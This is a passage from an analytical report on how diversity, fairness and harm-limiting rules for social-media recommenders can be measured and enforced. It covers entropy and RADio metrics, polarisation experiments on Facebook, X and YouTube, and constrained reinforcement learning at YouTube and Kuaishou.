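If a teenager's history is 80% dieting videos and 20% music, a feed with the same proportions is perfectly calibrated and has an entropy of 0.72 bits. A feed split evenly between the two has a higher entropy, 1 bit, but is less well calibrated, with a calibration score of 0.28 rather than 0 (using base-2 logarithms). This is one form of the conflict between diversity and accuracy that the Commission's guidelines do not resolve.

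### Measures from theories of democracy

Entropy and distance can be used to measure variety in a music app as well as a newspaper, but they don't capture why anyone would want a varied news feed. Natali Helberger, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, used theories of democracy to describe four models of a news recommender. *Recommenders with a mission*, which she co-wrote, turns these models into five measures: calibration, fragmentation (how little different users' feeds overlap), activation (how emotional the articles are), representation (the balance of viewpoints) and alternative voices (the presence of people from minority groups).

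The models require different and sometimes opposite scores. This table simplifies the one in the *RADio* paper.

| Model | What the recommender is for | Overlap between users' feeds | Tone | Share of each viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Serving each person's own interests | Low | No target | No target |
| Participatory | Equipping people to be active citizens | High | Somewhat emotional | As in society |
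| Deliberative | Debate between opposing views | High | Neutral | Equal |
| Critical | Giving a platform to unheard voices | No target | Emotional | The reverse of the usual balance |

A feed of mostly celebrity news and cat videos is acceptable under the liberal model if the reader chose it, but would fail under the participatory model. Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider no model inherently better than another and leave the choice to each media organisation. That is reasonable for a newspaper with an editorial line, but harder to apply to a platform whose users include most of a country's voters.

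*RADio* puts all five measures on one scale with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a reference distribution P, a feed Q and their average M = (P + Q)/2, this is

JS = ½ Σ P × log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q × log₂(Q ÷ M)

The reported score is the square root, which always lies between 0 and 1. P is the user's history for calibration, the supply of articles for representation, and another user's feed for fragmentation. The framework also weights items in proportion to 1 divided by their rank, so in a list of ten, the first item counts for 34% of the total and the last for about 3%.

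Suppose that 70% of the available articles on a dispute take one side and 30% take the other. Ignoring rank, a feed with the same split has a divergence score of 0, which is the target under the participatory model. An even split, the target under the deliberative model, scores 0.17, and the reversed split, the target under the critical model, scores 0.34. But a feed that gives the majority side 87% of the places scores about 0.18, almost the same as the even split, because the score measures how far the feed departs from the available articles but not in which direction. An auditor who saw only the score could not tell whether the recommender was showing more of the minority view or less.

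*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that the framework's scores have no built-in meaning of "good" or "bad". *D-RDW* (2025), which tests a method for diversifying news, advises looking at the underlying data first. Its dataset mentioned political parties unequally, so the method's developers aimed for a large divergence from that dataset. In the Microsoft News experiment, the recommender that picked articles at random diverged most on every measure. *RADio* does not intend the scores to serve as thresholds, and a legislator who used them that way would have to decide what level of divergence to aim for.

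### Labels, windows and tastes

The choice of labels also affects measurements on real data. *RADio* reports an average divergence between recommendations and readers' histories of around 0.6 when articles are labelled by broad category, such as "sports", and around 0.8 when they are labelled by subcategory, such as American football or baseball. Some labels are hard to produce. The paper counts any named person without a Wikipedia page as a minority voice, a method it calls largely oversimplified. Even a correct label can mislead, because an article attacking a minority politician and a sympathetic profile both count as mentioning that politician.

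Auditors can label content themselves instead of relying on the platform's labels, though their accuracy will vary by subject. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, could infer a political video's leaning from what a user sees on the recommendation page. It was right for 91% of videos on the minimum wage but only 69% of videos on gun control. Current models would probably do better and could work from the full video, but an auditor would still need to report an error rate for each subject.

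Whether the labels describe topics, sources or viewpoints is a separate choice. Ten videos about the minimum wage by ten different creators, eight in favour of raising it and two against, have a topic entropy of 0, a source entropy of 3.32 bits and a viewpoint entropy of 0.72 bits. X's rule against repeated posts from the same account, described earlier, increases source diversity, but a feed can comply with it even if every account makes the same argument.

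The time window over which diversity is measured also changes the score. Ten dieting videos on Monday and ten football videos on Tuesday give an entropy of 0 for each day but 1 bit for the two days together. In *RADio*, including past recommendations along with current ones reduced divergence from the reader's history by an average of 0.06 for the neural recommenders. It fell by 0.03 even for the random recommender, partly because a longer list is more likely to include the smaller categories. Over a month, almost any feed will look varied. A month may be the right window for assessing the news someone reads, but it would hide a night of nothing but dieting videos. Scores from windows of different lengths are also not comparable, because the maximum entropy is 2.32 bits for five videos and 3.32 for ten.

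Even with agreed labels and an agreed window, a low score does not prove the algorithm is at fault. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, give the example of an Instagram user who watches only dog videos, even when the app suggests others. They propose measuring how the recommendations would change if the user behaved differently. One such measure, reachability, is how high a user can raise the probability of being recommended a particular item by changing a limited number of past ratings. If a few changes bring in cat videos, the user's taste explains the narrow feed better than the algorithm does. This is a good test of how much control users have, but it matters less for a rule meant to protect children from repeated dieting videos, because a teenager who seeks them out may be the one most at risk.

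### Political attitudes

Much of the experimental research on exposure concerns politics, especially affective polarisation, or hostility towards supporters of the other party. Academics and Meta together ran the largest early experiments, on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues found that the median American user got about half of their feed from friends, pages and groups with the same political leaning, and 15% from sources with the opposite leaning. They then moved posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group for three months. Among the study's 23,377 users, the treatment group got 36.2% of its content from like-minded sources, against 53.7% in the control group.

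Attitudes did not measurably change. On eight measures, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which is small relative to how widely people's answers vary. One reason may be that the share of opposing content rose by only about 7 percentage points, while the share from sources with no clear leaning rose by about 10. Political posts also made up only about 7% of the median user's feed. A companion experiment that replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones found no detectable effect on polarisation either.

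One objection is that long-time Facebook users may no longer change their views, while a narrow feed could still polarise someone new to a subject. Liu and colleagues addressed this by making recommendations more slanted rather than less. They built a copy of YouTube's interface, filled it with real videos on gun control or the minimum wage, and let people choose what to watch next from four suggestions. For half of the participants, two suggestions agreed with the previous video and two opposed it, while for the others, three agreed and one opposed. About 2,500 people took part in each of three studies of this kind, watching for an average of 23 minutes. In a fourth study, participants watched fixed sequences, some of which became steadily more extreme, bringing the total to 8,883 participants.

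The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Conservatives chose a share of liberal videos 12 percentage points lower than with balanced suggestions. Opinions on the two policies barely moved, except for shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in the third study. The researchers could have reliably detected effects of 0.02 to 0.04. For moderates, the slant of the assigned first video mattered more than the mix of suggestions that followed. The researchers note that their results do not cover exposure over months or years, or unusually susceptible people.

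A different kind of intervention had more effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of consenting users. A language model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and marked those with at least four. The marked posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others, with a control group for each. The study was later published in *Science* (The Decoder, *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*).

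Of the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate shifts of this size with about three years of change in American attitudes. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The researchers did not measure how long the effect lasted after the experiment.

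An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre suggests this could reconcile the mixed evidence, because changing the ideological balance of a feed often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. That explanation fits the studies above, but it weakens the case for diversity rules, because moving hostile posts down targets a type of content and may leave the feed no more varied. It also involves a political choice. In Helberger's terms, it brings a feed closer to the deliberative model and further from the critical one, in which angry and provocative speech is valuable.

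*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a longer trial, points to a modest effect. It tested five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit, using an extension that could also add posts. The 9,386 participants, including a control group, had kept the extension for at least a week, while thousands of others removed it sooner. Over six months around the 2024 election, the new rankings lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations on average, according to the abstract published by the Social Science Research Council. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Users also reported more negative experiences on social media.

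Feeds can change people's political views without changing their hostility towards political opponents. In the experiment cited earlier from *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made answers on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, and neither switch significantly affected affective polarisation.

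The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then stayed in their chronological feeds. Turning the algorithm off may therefore not undo its effects, which matters for rules that require an option without personalisation, such as Article 38 of the DSA. Such lasting effects could also explain the null results on Facebook, where the researchers likewise removed an influence that people had been exposed to for years.

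All of these experiments changed feeds for only a small fraction of users. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that this design misses changes in the supply of content. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, people who post would adapt to what the new ranking rewards. The effect of a legal rule could therefore be larger than in any of these trials, or different in kind.

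### Harmful repetition

In its guidelines on minors, the Commission is concerned about teenagers who see one dieting video after another. The political experiments offer little evidence on this because their participants were adults and their main outcomes were opinions. The closest result is from Piccardi and colleagues, whose participants reported their mood in surveys placed inside the feed. Those who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, but the difference had disappeared in the survey after the experiment. This effect came from removing upsetting posts, so it is weak evidence on whether spacing them out would help.

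Ethical concerns limit what researchers can test. Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded content but, for ethical reasons, did not increase it. Liu and colleagues avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism. Assigning teenagers to a feed full of extreme dieting content would be unethical. A trial that reduces repetition for some users raises fewer problems, and the platforms are best placed to run one. TikTok has run an experiment with dispersion, its name for techniques that spread similar videos apart.

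General diversity scores are also poorly suited to limiting repeated exposure to a particular theme. A feed of ten videos with three on dieting and one on each of seven other topics has an entropy of 2.85 bits, which is higher than the 2.32 bits of ten videos spread evenly over five harmless topics. A minimum-entropy rule could therefore allow the feed with the dieting videos and reject the other. Counting the videos on a theme within a fixed window is simpler and measures the harm more directly. But a count that is safe for most teenagers may be too high for one with an eating disorder.

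### Exposure for creators

Fairness to creators is easier to audit than the other two aims in one respect, because exposure is itself the outcome. An auditor with access to the platform's records can count how often it recommends each creator, without having to show that the recommendations changed anyone's views or mood.

The alternative-voices measure in *Recommenders with a mission* can be adapted to video creators. It divides a protected group's share of recommendations by its share of the videos, then divides that by the same ratio for everyone else. If creators from a minority make 20% of the videos and get 10% of the recommendations, the score is (10 ÷ 20) ÷ (90 ÷ 80), or 0.44. On average, each of their videos gets 44% as much exposure as a video by someone else. A score of 1 would mean parity.

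Recommenders appear to redistribute exposure on a large scale. In the Kuaishou test described earlier, views of very new videos on the main app fell by nearly half while comments rose. A platform that looked only at engagement would have counted this as a success. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. Both shifts are large compared with the effects on users' attitudes.

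Measuring exposure is easier than deciding what distribution would be fair. Equal exposure for every account would reward people who open many accounts. It would also conflict with Kuaishou's cap on content farms, which deliberately makes exposure less equal. Exposure in proportion to supply would similarly favour whoever uploads most. Parity between groups would require the platform or the auditor to record who belongs to a minority, and many creators might not welcome that.

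### Time in the app and retention

The experiments suggest that moderate changes in diversity have little effect on engagement, so platforms may have less reason to resist diversity rules. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on Facebook, although people in the treatment group saw 255 items on a typical day instead of 267. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time, reposts or likes on X. Both studies could have missed small losses that a platform would care about. Kuaishou's engineers, for example, treat a 0.1% change in viewing time as significant.

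The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* announced the longest trial. Its title is a generous reading of the results, since active use rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit. The participants also did a good part of their browsing on desktop computers, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how people use a short-video app on a phone.

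The effect of balanced suggestions on viewing time can depend on the viewer. In one of Liu and colleagues' studies, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer when the suggestions were slanted. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes earlier when the suggestions were slanted. The researchers suggest that these moderates leaned somewhat left, so they enjoyed more of the same after a liberal video but not after a conservative one. If so, balanced suggestions reduce viewing time when the slant suits the viewer and increase it otherwise.

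The commercial argument could favour variety when the goal is retention, meaning whether users come back weeks or months later, rather than time in the app. People may tire of a repetitive feed even if each video holds their attention. Vrijenhoek and colleagues mention this argument in *Diversity of What?* and add that it has been challenging to show empirically. An experiment would have to run long enough for boredom to set in and separate the effect of boredom from other reasons people leave an app.

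Some recommenders learn from data how much weight to give diversity. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a deployed method that combines several objectives, such as clicks, shares and diversity, into a weighted score. The system learns the weights that best serve an overall goal such as long-term retention. Diversity therefore keeps its weight only while it helps the business, and a change in users' behaviour could reduce that weight to almost nothing. A legal requirement would have to be met even then, so engineers would need to build it in as a limit that the learning process cannot override.

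## How a constraint is built into the recommender

Engineers can impose a rule by removing items before ranking, re-ranking the finished list, subtracting a penalty from the reward, or training the recommender under an explicit constraint. Their choice affects whether the rule holds for every video, for every list, or only on average. They can also combine these methods.

### Removing items before ranking

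A filter deletes disallowed items from the candidates, so the ranking model never scores them. Filtering suits rules such as the British one that keeps suicide and self-harm content out of children's feeds. The recommender cannot show a removed video, however much viewing time it would bring, and retraining the model does not weaken the rule.

The guarantee covers only the items that the filter recognises. Harmful items it misses stay among the candidates, and a recommender that maximises viewing time will favour them if people watch them for longer. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the remaining candidates is harmful and the recommender picks such videos three times as often as others. About 3 in 1,000 recommended videos will then be harmful, so the filter's error rate among the candidates understates users' exposure.

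Most classifiers give a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off. If 1,000 recommended videos each have a 2% chance of being spam, a filter that removes only videos rated above 50% lets all of them through, although about 20 are spam. *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints* (Brantley, Fang and colleagues, 2023) suggests limiting the expected exposure to spam across all users, which would take these small probabilities into account. The method needs a well-calibrated classifier, meaning that about 2% of the videos it rates at 2% are spam.

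A filter that judges items one at a time cannot prevent repetition. A generative recommender such as Kuaishou's OneRec has no separate set of candidates to filter, so engineers have to block items while the model generates them or remove them afterwards.

### Re-ranking the list

Re-ranking changes a list that the model has already scored. For example, the system might go through the 50 highest-scoring videos in order to fill ten places, skipping dieting videos once it has included two. Each list then has at most two videos labelled "dieting", and an outsider can check this from the lists alone.

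The system can only choose from the candidates it receives. If 45 of the 50 candidates are about dieting and the rule allows only two of them, the system can fill just seven of the ten places without breaking the rule. *DEGR* (2026) describes a re-ranking system on the home page of the Chinese online retailer JD, and reports that its diversity constraint had more effect when the earlier stages supplied more items. In a seven-day live test, the system raised click-through by 1.22% with the constraint and by 0.72% without it.

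A rule that applies to each list separately can fail across consecutive lists. If one list ends with two dieting videos and the next begins with two, the user sees four in a row. To prevent this, the system needs a record of what it has already shown. Re-ranking also leaves the reward unchanged, so the main model keeps favouring the theme and may fill the free places with the closest content the label does not cover, such as extreme gym routines.

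### Subtracting a penalty

Engineers can instead change what the recommender learns by subtracting a penalty from the reward each time it shows an unwanted kind of video. This is easy to add to an existing system, but choosing the size of the penalty is difficult.

Suppose viewers watch each video on one theme for 40 seconds and every other video for 30, and the platform wants the theme to make up at most 30% of the feed. If the recommender subtracts a penalty of 8 seconds from each video on the theme, those videos still score 32, higher than the others, so the feed doesn't change. If the penalty is 12 seconds, they score 28 and disappear from the feed.

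| Rule | Theme's share of the feed | Average viewing per video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40 seconds |
| Penalty of 8 | 100% | 40 seconds |
| Penalty of 12 | 0% | 30 seconds |
| Cap of 30% | 30% | 33 seconds |

At a penalty of exactly 10, both kinds of video are worth 30. Every mix of the two is then worth the same, so the theme could make up anything from 0 to 100% of recommendations.

Real feeds react less abruptly because videos differ. Suppose the theme's advantage is spread evenly between 0 and 20 seconds across places in the feed. A penalty of 14 then leaves the theme in the 30% of places where its advantage exceeds 14 seconds. If creators improve these videos and every advantage grows by 2 seconds, the same penalty leaves the theme in 40% of places, and the feed no longer meets the rule.

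Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because it also counts later rewards. Suppose a user who watches a video on the theme stays for one more video, worth 30 seconds, but leaves after any other video. With a penalty of 12, the video on the theme is worth 40 − 12 + 30 = 58, so the recommender still shows it.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They construct a simple problem in which every penalty below 1 fails to enforce the limit and every penalty above 1 overshoots it, so no fixed value gives the best solution within the limit. They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 penalties they tried came within a percentage point of the target. The closest one that met the requirement reached 74% accuracy, while a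 method that adjusted the penalty during training hit the target and reached 84%. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty.

Their other objection concerns accountability. If a company states a limit of 30%, anyone with the data can check whether the company keeps to it, and raising it to 40% is clearly a change of rule. If the company has only a penalty, it can lower the penalty from 14 to 12 and call this routine tuning. Such a small change may go unnoticed, but in the example above it raises the theme's share from 30% to 40%.

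Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that penalties are still reasonable for soft preferences, such as a platform's wish for a little more variety. Kuaishou's rule on content farms, described earlier, mixes a constraint with a penalty. It sets a target for the farms' share but reduces the reward by a fixed factor, so nothing ensures that the share returns to the target.

### Training under a constraint

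With the fourth method, engineers write the limit itself into the training problem. The standard form is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the arrangement of states, actions and rewards described earlier, with the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds other quantities, called costs, and a limit on each:

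maximise E[Σ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to E[Σ γᵗ × cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every cost i

Here E is the expected value, sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, r is the reward, and γ is the discount factor for later steps. The cost cᵢ might be 1 for a dieting video and 0 for anything else, and dᵢ is the limit on its total. If the constraint sets a minimum, such as a minimum number of likes, the inequality is reversed.

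Algorithms commonly solve this problem by putting a price on the limit. The price is called the Lagrange multiplier, written λ. In the example with a 30% cap, let x be the theme's share of the feed. The recommender then maximises

40x + 30(1 − x) − λ(x − 0.3)

The last term lowers the expression when the theme's share is above 30% and raises it when the share is below. If λ is 10, this exactly cancels the 10 extra seconds that the theme adds, and the expression equals 33 whatever x is. The value of λ for this limit is therefore 10 seconds, which is also what the platform would gain for each additional video on the theme if it relaxed the rule slightly. Raising the cap from 30% to 31%, for example, would raise average viewing from 33 to 33.1 seconds. If λ were 0, the recommender would lose no viewing time by keeping to the limit.

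An engineer who uses a penalty has to guess this number, while a constrained method finds it during training. After each round, the algorithm updates the price:

new λ = λ + η × (x − 0.3), or 0 if the result is negative

The step size η controls how fast the penalty on the theme changes. With η = 5 and a starting penalty of 0, the recommender shows only the theme, so the penalty rises to 3.5, then 7, then 10.5. The penalty is now high enough that the recommender stops showing the theme, and the penalty falls to 9. The theme then returns, and the penalty rises again. Over many rounds, the theme's share averages 30%, but in almost any round it is 0 or 100%.

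Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is a general problem. In their example, an agent moves between three places and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them. No fixed weighting of the rewards can ensure that it learns to do so. They prove that, under certain conditions, a system that keeps updating the weights while it runs will meet its limits in the long run. But engineers cannot stop the updates at an arbitrary moment and assume the resulting policy meets the limits. In the earlier recommender example, a system with its weight frozen at 9 would show only the theme, and one with its weight frozen at 10.5 would never show it.

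Such swings are smaller when videos and users differ, and engineers can reduce them further. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data. A limit can also be impossible to meet. The penalty for violating it then often keeps rising, which engineers can take as a warning.

### Whose feed the limit protects

The standard formula constrains an expected total, and an average over all users can hide very uneven treatment. Suppose all users see the same number of videos and watch those outside the theme for 30 seconds each. A tenth of users watch videos on the theme for 20 seconds longer, and everyone else watches them for only 5 seconds longer. The platform caps the theme at 10% of all recommendations.

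The optimiser gives the whole allowance to the tenth of users whose viewing time rises most. Their feeds consist entirely of the theme, nobody else sees any of it, and the theme's average share across the platform is exactly 10%. Average viewing is 30 + 0.1 × 20, or 32 seconds. Spreading the allowance evenly would give an average of 30.65 seconds. The recommender therefore increases viewing by concentrating the theme on the users who watch it longest. If the theme is dieting, those users may include the people the rule was meant to protect.

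A 10% cap for each user prevents the recommender from concentrating the theme on a few people, as it can under a platform-wide cap. The theme's share falls from 100% to 10% for the tenth of users who had been seeing nothing else, and rises from 0 to 10% for everyone else. Average watch time is 1.35 seconds per video lower than under the platform-wide cap. Allowing one more video on the theme would now add 20 seconds of watch time if it went to a user in the first group and 5 seconds if it went to anyone else, so a single platform-wide figure no longer describes the effect of the limit.

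Brantley and colleagues make a similar distinction in their examples of long-term limits. Some apply across all users, such as a limit on exposure to spam, and others apply to one person, such as a weekly maximum of push messages. One example comes from a legal settlement that, as they describe it, requires Meta to show each housing advertisement equally to protected groups over the advertisement's lifetime. Their system tracks progress towards each target as requests arrive and adjusts the rankings to meet it with as little loss of engagement as possible. The limits are soft, because the system receives a fixed penalty for each unit by which it misses a target. If the penalty is too low, the system may score higher by missing the target.

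Even a strict cap per user depends on the period it covers, as diversity scores do. For someone who watches 100 videos a day, a monthly cap of 10% would allow about 300 dieting videos, enough to fill three days. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) covers stricter constraints, which limit the probability of exceeding a total or the average total in the worst cases. The method adds the running total of each constrained quantity to the state, so a recommender would keep count of the dieting videos a user has already seen. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) adjusts a penalty within a single list, after the model picks each item. The penalty rises quickly when the list is breaking the constraint and falls once the list meets it again.

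Neither the probability limit nor the price for each list is an absolute guarantee. Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili (2026) tested how much difference this makes in *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*. They used data from Kuaishou to simulate recommendations from eight video categories for 100 users, and allowed each category at most five places in any 20 consecutive recommendations. A sequence of 5,000 recommendations contains 4,981 of these 20-recommendation windows. This table gives the average results.

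| Method | Windows that broke the limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4,241 | 0.498 |
| Adjustable price for each category | 4,163 | 0.488 |
| Choice only among categories still allowed | 0 | 0.488 |

The method that uses penalties lost as much reward as the exact method and still broke the limit in 84% of windows. That figure does not measure the size of the violations, and a feed that averages five places in 20 will often have six in a given window. Still, a rule that applies to every window needs a method that checks each one. The exact method reduced the reward by about 2% here, which is small for a legal requirement but large by Kuaishou's commercial standards. The simulated users had fixed tastes, so the experiment does not show how people would react to the more varied feed.

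Checking only the next choice works here because 19 earlier recommendations cannot use up the allowances of all eight categories. With more complicated rules, a choice that is allowed now can leave no permitted choice later, so the system has to plan ahead. Hosseini and colleagues also tested a planning method, which broke no limits and earned a slightly lower reward of 0.484.

### Constraints at YouTube

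*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) provides more recent evidence of constrained reinforcement learning than the 2018 work described earlier. It reports that YouTube launched the system on the watch page, then on the home page and Shorts. The system maximises a measure of long-term user satisfaction while keeping secondary measures above set minimums. When the weights used to combine these measures were fixed, engineers often had to search for new ones after adding a feature or changing the model. The system now updates the weights during training and picks those that change the main objective least.

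In a follow-up, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe how YouTube protects such minimums, which they call guardrails, when engineers change something else. For a small fraction of requests, the system shows randomly chosen videos in prominent positions and records how users respond. It uses these records to estimate how each set of weights would affect the protected measures, then picks the smallest weights that meet every guardrail. It repeats this regularly, for example daily.

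The researchers tested the method on a model they had altered in a way known to lower one protected measure. With a fixed weight, the measure fell by 13.4% in a live experiment. With the automatic method, it fell by 2.25%, still more than the 0.8% by which routine retraining typically moves it. The system had met the guardrail according to its own estimate, but that estimate was imperfect, with a correlation of 0.82 to the real change across 100 past experiments.

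The paper gives little detail about what the guardrails protect. It describes one measure as a property of videos and the other as governing how the system ranks different formats. Chang and colleagues list "responsibility" among the objectives of modern recommenders, so engineers could presumably use the same method for a safety rule. These results don't show whether YouTube does.

### Kuaishou's two-stage method

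The study of Kuaishou by Cai and colleagues gives the most detailed public account of a constrained recommender in use. The recommender has to increase viewing time without letting other responses fall below the minimum levels mentioned earlier. The team found that the usual approach, which multiplies each response by a weight and adds the results into one reward, worked poorly. One reason is that every video produces a viewing time, while other responses are rare. In the public dataset they used, only 1.61% of records include a like and 0.24% a comment, so the model learns little about these responses from the combined reward. Searching for a good weight for every response also takes a lot of training time.

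Their method splits the training into two stages. They first train a separate policy for each of the other responses, for example one that tries only to increase likes. They then train the main policy to maximise viewing time while staying close to these earlier policies. In the live test there was only one earlier policy, for interactions such as shares and comments. The target for the main policy is then

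π(a|s) ∝ π₂(a|s) × exp[A(s, a) ÷ λ]

Here π₂ is the probability that the interaction policy would show video a in state s, and A is the video's expected advantage in viewing time. If the interaction policy is equally likely to show two videos, but one has an advantage 10 seconds larger, the main policy favors that one. It is 2.7 times as likely to show it as the other when λ is 10, but only 1.1 times as likely when λ is 100, because a larger λ keeps the main policy closer to the interaction policy.

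This training does not directly use the minimum levels from the original problem. The method limits the distance between policies rather than the number of likes or shares, and the team used the same fixed λ for every constraint. An earlier version of the paper, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), explains that it is hard in practice to specify the level a constraint should require. That is a serious obstacle to using such a method for a legal limit, because the law would have to state that level.

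The offline test used records from 26,858 users and the 150 most-viewed videos. The team estimated how each method would have performed by giving more weight to recorded choices that the method would have made more often. Compared with a model that imitated the logged recommendations, the two-stage method raised viewing time by 2.2%, likes by 18.8% and comments by 15.6%, and lowered presses of the "hate" button by 18.8%. A standard constrained method raised viewing time by 1.7%, but also raised "hate" presses by 28.1%. Increasing λ beyond a certain point worsened even the other responses it was meant to protect, because the constraint interfered with learning.

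For the live test, the team randomly divided users between the existing ranking model and the alternatives. They trained the models for a couple of days, then froze them and compared the results within one day.

| Method, compared with the existing model | Viewing time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward with a fixed weight | +0.31% | −0.71% | +0.15% | −1.31% |
| Interaction policy alone | +0.12% | +5.01% | +1.95% | −0.10% |
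| Two-stage method | +0.38% | +3.38% | +1.73% | −0.62% |

The two-stage method produced more viewing time than the interaction policy but a smaller increase in shares. Comments fell, but by less than the 1% that the team treats as significant for interactions. The 2023 paper labels the first row as a constrained method, but the earlier version reports the same four figures for an ordinary algorithm with a fixed weighted reward. The live results therefore do not show that the two-stage method beats one that adjusts its weights to meet a stated limit.

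These constraints protect commercial goals, but the 2022 version says that shares and comments "could be sacrificed mildly" for viewing time, because viewing time reflects users' attention, which companies compete for. A dieting video that people watch to the end and send to friends would do well on every measure in the live test. The offline measures included use of the "hate" button, the clearest sign in the dataset that a user objects to something, but the live measures did not.

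### A recommender that discourages long sessions

In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026, AAMAS conference) tried a goal closer to the regulators' concerns about compulsive use. One module of their recommender earns a point when a simulated user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. A second module earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one when use is prolonged. This works more like a penalty than a constraint, because it sets no limit on session length.

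The simulated users also learn from rewards. Part of each user's behaviour is habit, which repeats whatever has paid off before, and part is planning, which considers later consequences. A parameter β sets the balance:

value of an action = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

Simulated users can pursue a healthy goal, wait, or use social media. A short session can turn into a long one, in some cases with a probability of 50%, and long sessions can have harmful after-effects. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user and compared their recommender with one in which both modules were designed to increase engagement.

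With the engagement-driven recommender, most users for whom most content was addictive ended up in the "addicted" category. Adding the module that discourages long sessions made balanced use more common, but over time many users left the platform. The results were more stable when the engagement module learned more slowly, and best when each module also learned from the other's feedback, which substantially reduced addiction across all types of user. The paper gives no figures for these findings, so readers cannot judge how large the improvement was or how much engagement remained.

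"Addicted" is a technical term here for a simulated user who too often picks short-term rewards over the best long-term choice. *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, an earlier study by the same group (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025), used a broader definition that covered any user who did not follow the best policy. It also found far more addiction when the simulated users could not see that a healthy alternative existed. That result is plausible, but it follows from how the researchers built the users and their surroundings.

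A simulation can show that a design fails even under favourable assumptions, as when the simulated users abandoned the platform. It cannot show how many real people would use an app compulsively, whether they would respond to the recommender by sleeping more or by opening a rival app, or how much revenue a platform would lose. The researchers list synthetic data, simplified users and the absence of social interaction as limitations. They also decide which states are healthy in the simulation, whereas a real platform would have to infer harm from signals such as night-time use.

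## Rules set inside companies, and proposals to share the decision

However a constraint is built, someone has to define what it limits and how strictly. Legislators have mostly left both choices open, so company staff make them. Policy staff interpret the legal duty and describe the content it covers, and engineers choose a measure and set the constraint's strength. The company then tests the change on some users, compares their behaviour with that of other users, and decides whether to launch it.

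### From a duty to a number

YouTube describes much of this process in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, using the example of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking the site's rules without doing so. Human evaluators follow published guidelines to judge whether a video is, for instance, inaccurate, intolerant or potentially harmful, and their answers determine its score. A classifier learns to predict these judgements for every video on the site, and the recommender demotes the videos that the classifier labels borderline. YouTube aims for less than 0.5% of all views to come from recommendations of borderline videos.

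That figure depends on the guidelines, the cut-off score, the size of the demotion and the target. YouTube's account gives the target and outlines the guidelines, but omits the cut-off score and the size of the demotion. If the company raised the cut-off so that the classifier caught half as many videos, the measured share of borderline views would probably fall, even though users might be seeing more of this material.

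Some of TikTok's rules on repetition are more exact than others. According to TikTok's *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021), the app won't recommend two videos in a row by the same creator or with the same sound, which anyone can check. The company also said it was testing ways to avoid series of similar videos about subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness or breakups, but did not specify how many videos make a series. A computer can look up a video's creator and sound, but it needs a classifier to recognise sadness, and someone has to decide how much of it to allow.

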